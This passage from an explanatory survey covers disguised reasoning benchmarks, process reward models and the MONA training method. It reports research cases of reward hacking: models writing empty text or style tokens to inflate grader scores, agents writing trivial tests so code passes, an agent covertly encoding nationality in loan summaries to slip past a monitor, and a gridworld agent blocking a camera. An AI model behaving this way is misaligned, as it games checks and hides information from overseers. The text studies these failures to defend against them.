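In the disguised version, *a* craves *b*, and the goal is for *b* to crave *c*. Only overcoming *b* from *c* achieves this goal, and that action requires Pain for *b*. Attacking *b* would produce the Pain, but it requires Province for *b*, which is missing while *a* craves *b*. Feasting *a* from *b* supplies the Province but removes Harmony, which the attack also requires. Succumbing *a* restores Harmony. So the plan is to feast *a* from *b*, succumb *a*, attack *b* and overcome *b* from *c*.

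The new names block the mental picture of a stack and any remembered plan in ordinary words, but they don't force the model to reason through the rules as above. It could notice that the rules match Blocksworld and translate the puzzle back, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) includes a prompt for doing this. It could remember the disguised puzzles, which have been public since 2023. It could also solve any Blocksworld puzzle without search by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stack from the bottom up. In this example, that method gives the same four moves, so the plan doesn't reveal which method the model used.

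Early language models almost always failed disguised problems. *PlanBench* (2022, later updated with GPT-4 results) reports that GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 (4.3%), and 12 of 600 when the new names were random instead of misleading. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the same problems in the published disguise, and 37.3% in a new disguise made of random strings. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) still used the test. o1-preview is now more than two years old, and current models would probably do much better.

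The fall from 97.8% to 52.8% is not a reliable measure of the share of problems that o1-preview had solved by recall, because the disguise changes other things too. For example, a safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering a Mystery Blocksworld prompt because it rated the content, which is full of references to attacks and pain, as possibly dangerous.

Random strings avoid such associations but may be harder for a model to read. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) found that ChatGPT reasoned worse about relations with garbled names of four to eight letters than about relations with labels such as "r1". Part of the suggested explanation is that models process text in chunks called tokens, and a garbled name breaks up into meaningless pieces. The further fall to 37.3% could mean that o1-preview had seen the published disguise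 in training, or only that random strings are hard for it to read. The researchers also changed the prompt format, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that the amount of reasoning o1-preview produced on the ordinary problems didn't track the amount of search they required. Similarly, the maze models' traces on unfamiliar mazes didn't track the length of the real A\* search. So o1-preview was probably not just running a standard search, but this evidence doesn't show what it was doing instead.

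### Languages in a new spelling

A Linguistics Olympiad problem gives school students some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations. The students have to work out the rules and apply them to new examples. A model that already knows the language can answer without working out the rules. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by respelling the language in 82 problems from the UK competition.

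Swapping letters at random would ruin some problems. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" depends on the last vowel before it: *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. A student can find the rule by grouping the vowels into these pairs, but a respelling that split the pairs would hide it. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for each problem specifying which letters could be swapped. In the Turkish problem, one vowel pair can replace another, but each pair has to stay together. For example, *evsiz* ("homeless") might become *oktum*, with the pair o and u replacing e and i.

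The rulesets treat combinations like the English "sh" as single letters, and they preserve loanwords that would give a solver a starting point. The researchers also removed the language's name and other clues to its identity. Sampling up to six respellings of each problem gave 6,995 question parts, including the originals. Two team members with Olympiad experience checked the problems. Two medallists from the international competition independently examined a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning steps still led to the answers.

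The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, where 1 means every answer matched exactly. On the respelled problems, the top score was 0.48, from OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 scored 0.29 when the researchers counted only the worst version of each question, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But part of that drop would occur even if the model made mistakes at random, because the worst of several attempts is below average.

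Some of the score lost after respelling had clearly come from knowing the languages. Without the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got about 7% of the longer answers right in the original spelling, but only about 1% after respelling. In one case it had simply translated an English sentence into Welsh. On the harder problems, respelling also lowered scores more for widely spoken languages. Memorised answers can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4o's score also fell, from 0.16 to 0.09, on five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online.

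Unfamiliar spelling can lower scores even when it doesn't take away a shortcut. The researchers gave six of the easier problems to 172 people who spoke only English. Those given the original spelling averaged 21.7%, and those given a new spelling averaged 16.0%. This drop was smaller in points than the best models' drop on the full benchmark but larger in proportion, about a quarter compared with a fifth. On the same six problems, reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points, almost exactly as much as the people's. The comparison is rough, because only half the participants did better than guessing and the difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. Still, a drop of this size on easy problems doesn't show that a model had been relying on prior knowledge.

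Khouja and colleagues also checked whether the new spellings were breaking up into unhelpful tokens. They made a multilingual model, Aya 23, read the foreign text one character at a time. Its score fell from 0.087 to 0.053 on the original problems and from 0.050 to 0.035 on the respelled ones. Because a gap remained between the two versions, they concluded that tokens alone don't explain it. But when they put dashes between the letters instead, the gap nearly disappeared (0.051 against 0.045). Aya 23 got more than 90% of its answers wrong, so these results can't settle the question either way.

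They didn't train any model on the disguised problems, and they ask others not to in the dataset's licence. The closest they came to teaching the intended procedure was to include expert solution steps in the prompt for two problems, which raised four models' average score on the respelled versions from 0.66 to 0.76.

### Disguises that add work

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, introduced LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 reasoning questions that mostly change how a problem's facts are expressed, not just the names in it. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy when it was given no worked examples.

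| Type of question | Disguise | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | Rewrites the premises, for example with double negatives | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Family relations | Replaces one relation with a long chain of relatives | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Number series | Replaces numbers with planet names or codes | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Directions | Adds detours that cancel out | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both the original and disguised questions. Borah and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on surface patterns instead of understanding.

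However, several of the disguises add work. In one example, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes a six-leg route that ends in the same place. A model that adds up the legs without using a shortcut, and handles each one correctly 95% of the time, would get the short route right about 90% of the time and the long one about 74%. The human scores show that a careful person can do the extra work, but they don't show that a model's drop in accuracy comes from losing a remembered pattern.

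The rewording sometimes changes the meaning as well. One example replaces the statement that C is F's father with the statement that C is the only son of F's grandfather. If the grandfather is on the mother's side, C is F's uncle.

One of the number disguises may even encourage recall. It replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a standard program can compute but not directly reverse. Unless a model can run code, the most practical way to recover the numbers is to remember their hashes. In one case GPT-5 decoded the hashes, found the pattern and correctly worked out that the missing number was 31, but its final answer was 141, the number that would come after the end of the series.

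### Training with arbitrary labels

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, disguised tasks to change how models learn from examples in a prompt. A prompt might show several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and ask for the label of a new one. The model can ignore the examples because the labels reveal the task. The researchers removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed what to do. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 sets of such tasks, with about 30,000 different symbols.

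They then tested the models on 11 new sets of tasks. When the tasks had neither instructions nor meaningful labels, the largest model (540 billion parameters) improved from 58.1% to 63.6%, and the smallest (8 billion) improved from 44.2% to 52.8%. When the tasks had both, the largest model improved slightly, from 82.2% to 84.4%, but the smallest fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, perhaps because the training had overridden useful knowledge. The models also got better at inferring rules for changing lists of numbers, such as removing the last item, although the fine-tuning had included only ordinary language tasks. The smallest model gained 18.2 percentage points and the largest gained 3.6.

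To test whether the models followed the examples, Wei and colleagues swapped the meaningful labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative". A model that follows the examples should swap its answers too, while one that goes by the meaning of the labels will score below chance. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance. Afterwards they scored 26.5 to 34 points higher, which was only about chance on average, though clearly better on some tasks. Training on disguised tasks had made the models more likely to use the examples, but they didn't do so reliably when the labels had meaning. A designer who trains a model this way therefore can't assume that it will keep using the intended procedure on undisguised tasks.

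### Reading what the model writes

None of these studies measured whether disguising tasks makes a model easier to oversee. Symbol tuning was the only method that used disguise to change a model's habits, and it trained models to produce labels, which leave an overseer little reasoning to read.

The closest evidence comes from LingOly-TOO. Khouja and colleagues tried to use language models to find mistakes in the reasoning traces, but the models missed faulty steps and flagged sound ones. The researchers then read some traces themselves, from two problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved in every spelling. Some showed the model working out the grammar from the examples, for instance that verbs with the prefix *si-* go with "they". But the researchers found many more failures, including traces that repeated the same analysis and sometimes reached a different conclusion each time.

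A disguise can also make the trace harder for a person to follow. Few people could tell at a glance whether feasting *a* from *b* was a sensible move. If the designer replaced names one for one, a program with the key can translate the trace back into ordinary words. Rewritten premises have no such key, so an overseer has to untangle the same double negatives as the model.

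## Rewards for correct steps in mathematics

A program can check an A\* search or an iGSM solution because someone wrote down all the rules in advance. Most of the mathematics that language models write mixes prose and algebra, which no program can replay line by line. To reward correct steps there, developers have usually trained a second model to judge them. It is commonly called a *process reward model*, or step grader for short.

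### How a step grader works

A step grader starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers train it on another model's solutions, written one step per line, after people label the steps. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The grader learned to predict, after each step, whether all the steps so far were correct.

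Programs can supply labels too. The easiest method gives every step in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. Training on these labels produces an *outcome-trained grader*, which also gives a score after each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions newer work that trains step graders with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

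Developers can use the scores to choose among finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes what the model writes.

Either way, they need to turn the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, treated each score as the probability that the step was correct and multiplied them. Another option is to take the lowest score. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

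| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Short | 0.98, 0.98, 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Short, with the last step reworded | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Every extra step lowers the product a little, so it favours the original short solution, while the minimum favours the long one. The choice made little difference to Lightman and colleagues, whose grader picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

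Suppose the last step of the short solution is wrong, and rewording makes it more convincing without correcting it. The short solution then beats the long one under both rules. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Under Attack* how much wording alone can change a score. They searched for 100 tokens that, when added to the end of flawed solutions, would raise the scores given by a small open grader, Skywork-1.5B. On eight solutions to other problems, the same tokens raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The sequences found this way were mostly formatting and connecting words like "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack mostly failed on two larger graders.

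### Two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They fine-tuned one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on solutions written by people. This is process-based feedback because it supervises every step. They gave another version five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For both versions, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and either took the most common answer or used a grader to choose.

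| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
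| Human solutions, then outcome-trained grader's scores | Outcome-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step grader's scores | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a grader, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same number of right answers, but the outcome-trained model made many more mistakes in the steps leading to them. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the correct answer of 12.

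Surprisingly, the outcome-trained grader agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

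The figures for wrong steps are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. So the differences among the lowest figures mean little.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong answers that their current best grader rated highly, because the grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The grader trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting.

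The two graders had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large step grader in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. But even the large grader missed some mistakes. It accepted one solution that treated a sequence as repeating every 12 terms when it repeated every 10.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that this was good news for alignment. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, and competitive pressure can discourage developers from using them. This loss of capability is called an *alignment tax*. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse, and here it also improved performance, so OpenAI said it had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would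 generalise.

But the experiment tested only part of the argument. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the step grader's scores. They showed that a step grader is better at finding right answers among finished solutions, judging this by the answers, not the steps. They did not test whether a model trained on such scores would reason in a way people endorse and perform just as well. Uesato and colleagues had trained a model on a grader's scores, but only on easy problems and for at most five rounds.

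### Why DeepSeek left step rewards out of R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step graders and decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The training rewarded only correct results and correct formatting of the reasoning and answer. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

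DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using step rewards. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, DeepSeek wrote that a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered step graders good at ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

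DeepSeek also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would keep a model from discovering better ones. This objection applies to forcing any procedure, no matter how accurate the grader is. But the freedom made R1-Zero harder to oversee, because its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

### What happens when models train against a grader

Later experiments support DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using only a step grader's scores as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded about 4%. The other grader, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model was getting perfect scores by writing only "Alright, let's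 solve this problem step by step," which makes no mathematical claims and so contains no wrong steps.

To find out what Skywork was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since the model still solved almost none of its training problems.

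In this extreme test, the problems were far too hard for such a small model, so the intended procedure almost never earned a reward. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could solve many of its problems. They trained it on scores from a larger model, which compared each solution with a reference solution and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for the quality of its reasoning. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Then the solutions grew much longer and accuracy started to fall. Soon after step 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and by then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question. Meanwhile, the reward climbed to its maximum, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going well.

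Other models exploited graders by changing the number of steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), the scoring method penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a grader trained on human step labels with one trained without them. Models exploited both, but took longer to exploit the one trained without human labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates step graders as easier to exploit than rewards based on a known answer.

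The known answer can also protect a step grader. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the reasoning score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the collapse disappeared, but the best accuracy was only 46.7%, compared with 46.3% without a reasoning score. The gain was small partly because their training method compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. When all the solutions are right and get similar reasoning scores, the model learns almost nothing from them.

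They got 51.3% by making two separate comparisons, one of all the solutions by their answers and one of only those with correct answers by their reasoning. A high rating from the grader can no longer increase the reward for a long, wrong solution, but it still can for a solution with the right answer and a persuasive but unsound argument. The method also needs problems whose answers are already known.

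### Right answers through unjustified jumps

Rewarding only the answer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found six kinds of unsound solution behind correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way. Some relied on coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and others assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral. In a *miracle step*, the model writes the correct result without any prior justification. For example, when asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfied an equation, the model tried two wrong pairs, abruptly produced the right one, checked a single case and claimed there were no others.

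One possible explanation is that the model remembered the answer. To test this, the researchers made it answer without any written reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of unsound solution. This fits with memory but doesn't prove it, because the model might have worked out some answers internally or used features of the problem to narrow down the possibilities.

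Larger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 problems for which the small model's right answers had all rested on unsound reasoning. Some of the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose the problems for this difficulty, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. All these models are now more than a year old.

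The proposed fix was a *rubric reward*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, such as checking that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it. The criteria allowed any valid method, so they required sound reasoning without forcing a particular procedure. The researchers trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the criteria and used its scores as rewards. This model spotted unsound solutions better than an existing step grader, but 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

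Training on these rewards reduced the number of solutions with miracle steps from 175 to 50. It also roughly halved the number that ignored conditions such as not dividing by zero. Small errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one solution in 1,024 attempts that had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

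These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the scores that the small grader learned from, and judged the final solutions, so its blind spots could affect all three. The researchers did compare its judgements with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards their method. Second, training lasted only 200 steps. Tan and colleagues' model was still improving after that many, although steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent.

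Fewer miracle steps could mean that the model recalls answers less often, or that it has learned to write a derivation that leads to the answer it recalls. A student can learn from a sound derivation in either case, but in the second case it would mislead an overseer who reads it to find out where the answer came from.

### Rewarding whole proofs

DeepSeek returned to learned graders ten months after R1 to assess proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Human experts supplied the first training scores.

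The verifier could also earn full reward in an unintended way, by giving a bad proof the right score while listing made-up problems. So Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

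They also rewarded the model that wrote the proofs for assessing its own work honestly. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-analysis

A model that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect gets 0. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can get 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. The method measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it can't teach a model to admit mistakes that the verifier misses.

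Human experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. So training against a learned grader doesn't have to end in collapse. DeepSeek kept retraining its verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge, running many checks on each one to label it. It had wanted to avoid this extra work with R1, but in the last two rounds the labelling no longer needed people.

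### Checking an argument and checking where it came from

A step grader assesses only the text a model writes, not the computation inside the model. The written steps are as much a product as the final answer, though researchers often describe step rewards as supervising the process instead of the product. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, especially where the model might have reason to deceive.

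Step rewards can produce text with fewer invalid steps if the grader remains reliable, which helps anyone who needs to check or learn from an argument. But valid steps aren't evidence that the text describes how the model reached its answer, as Claude's account of its addition showed. None of these experiments tested whether changing a step would change the model's answer.

A machine-checked proof gives an overseer a much stronger guarantee about the argument than a learned grader, which predicts whether a step is correct. The model writes in a formal language, and a program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a simple example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A and then B, and A still holds. A rule for introducing "implies" then gives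 "B implies A", and applying it again gives the full statement. Adding "Therefore" and "Thus" to an invalid proof can't make the program accept it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* draws the same distinction between learned graders and programmatic checks.

A model can still earn the reward in unintended ways, but these are more limited. It might find a bug in the checker, add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, or prove a formal statement that doesn't mean what the person asking intended. A person still has to read the statement and its assumptions, but this can be far less work than reading the proof.

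A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether the model remembered it, found it after thousands of dead ends or started from a leaked answer. An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true has no reason to force a procedure. If they want to know whether the model used a leaked answer, they can't find out from the proof, however rigorous it is.

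## Rewards based on approval of each step, not on later results

Much of the work that developers want agents to do can't be divided into steps that are either valid or not, as a proof can. Emailing a supplier or postponing part of a project can be sensible or foolish, and it may take months to find out which. A developer can wait for the result and reward the actions that led to it, or can have an overseer judge beforehand whether each action seems like a good idea and reward the agent based on that judgement alone. In the second case, the intended procedure is any plan whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

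### Judging actions before their results

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, compares two ways of building an AI business adviser. One is to train it on business returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. The other is to train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them. People already rely on foresight for some projects. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

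Ought preferred foresight for two reasons. The results of long-term plans and policies often arrive too late to train on, if anyone can measure them at all. Systems can also game measures of results. A sufficiently capable system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a high score than doing the work.

Ought wanted to break long tasks into short ones that people could understand, and train a separate component for each. In a literature review, one component might search for papers and another might check whether a study was a randomised trial. But Ought recognised that developers would be tempted to train all the components together on the final result. This almost always improves the score, but the components soon stop doing the separate jobs they were built for. Computer vision and language processing had already moved from structured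 systems to ones trained on the final result.

A related proposal keeps the overseer's judgement but doesn't require small, understandable components. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), described a version that came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano by way of Holden Karnofsky. In this version, an AI could think unobserved for five hours before proposing to send an email, provided it couldn't affect the outside world in the meantime. The overseer judges only the proposal and doesn't learn how the AI came up with it.

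### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this proposal into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, also called *MONA* (2025), Rohin Shah confirmed that it was the same idea Byrnes had described. Training works like this:

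1. The designer divides the task into steps that an overseer can judge, such as single turns in a conversation.
2. The agent takes a step.
3. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This estimate is the *approval*. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can take as long as necessary.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely in future, based only on its immediate reward and the approval.

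The agent then continues with the task, but nothing that happens later changes how training treats the earlier step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it does. For an action at step 1 of a task with *T* steps, ordinary training tries to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval, A₁:

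r₁ + A₁

An agent trained with MONA can still learn long plans, because the overseer considers each step's likely later effects when approving it. But the agent has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps pay off in ways the overseer didn't foresee.

Rewarding each step, as developers have done in mathematics, doesn't by itself prevent later results from influencing how an agent learns to take earlier steps. If training still adds up the rewards from all the steps, the agent does best by taking steps that look good and also set up a high score later. In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same rewards and varied only whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

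In a hypothetical example, an agent writes tests for a program in step 1 and writes the program in step 2. Its reward at step 2 is the share of those tests that the program passes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Tests written at step 1 | Reward plus approval at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Ordinary training maximises | MONA maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04 | 0.5 |
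| Trivial | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.30 | 0.4 |
| Trivial, but the overseer likes them | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.50 | 0.6 |

The overseer slightly prefers thorough tests, but ordinary training still favours trivial ones because they make step 2 easier. To change this, the overseer would have to lower the score for trivial tests by more than 0.26, which requires knowing roughly how much the exploit is worth. Under MONA, a slight preference is enough, even if the overseer doesn't know that trivial tests set up an exploit. MONA wouldn't favour either kind if the overseer scored them equally, and it would reinforce trivial tests if the overseer mistakenly preferred them.

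Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this. When an agent chooses an action, ordinary training gives it an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the immediate state, reward and approval. The proof describes what training encourages but doesn't guarantee what the agent will learn. The agent could also stumble into an exploit if the exploit's first step happens to look good for other reasons.

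### Experiments with code, loans and boxes

The coding experiment resembled the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for each problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

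After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. The reward included a penalty for long programs, which further favored returning the input over sorting it. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The result held across ten runs of each method.

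In the loan experiment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. In their artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

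The ordinarily trained agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. It was passing on the nationality in its summaries in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. Its reward for writing a summary did not depend on the later decision, so training did not encourage it to hide information there.

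The monitor's penalty apparently didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still passed the information on covertly. A follow-up, *MONA three month later* (2025), suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. If so, an agent can learn to hide communication between steps even if its designer never penalises what it writes.

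The last experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is supposed to score only once. But it can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers calculated the best way to score with one box and based the approval for each move on how much it helped the agent do this.

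The researchers varied the horizon, which is how many future steps training took into account. With MONA's one-step horizon, the agent didn't block the camera, but with longer horizons it learned to. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking. But a designer who couldn't recognise the exploit would have trouble finding those horizons and would have to guess cautiously.

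The researchers also started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it out of the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack, and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

When the agent was a small neural network, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these numbers from data DeepMind released, so they aren't an independent replication.

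All these environments made it easy to exploit the reward over several steps. In early versions of the coding task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods taught it safe behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

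### When approval depends on results

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what the action leads to. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent in training couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to influence the frozen copy's decisions, and nationality affected the outcome again.

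Less direct ways of using results can cause the same problem. For example, an overseer might ask a prediction market how well each loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reinforce the exploit. The safest kind of approval in the paper's ranking, which is also the most restrictive, rewards an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task themselves. The main experiments used a looser kind, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

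Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval closer to what a developer might really have. One simple model estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to reward hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

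This is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The approval also needed a model that could recognise reward hacking, while MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise it. The largest practical gap in the method is still the lack of a way to produce approval good enough to train a useful agent.

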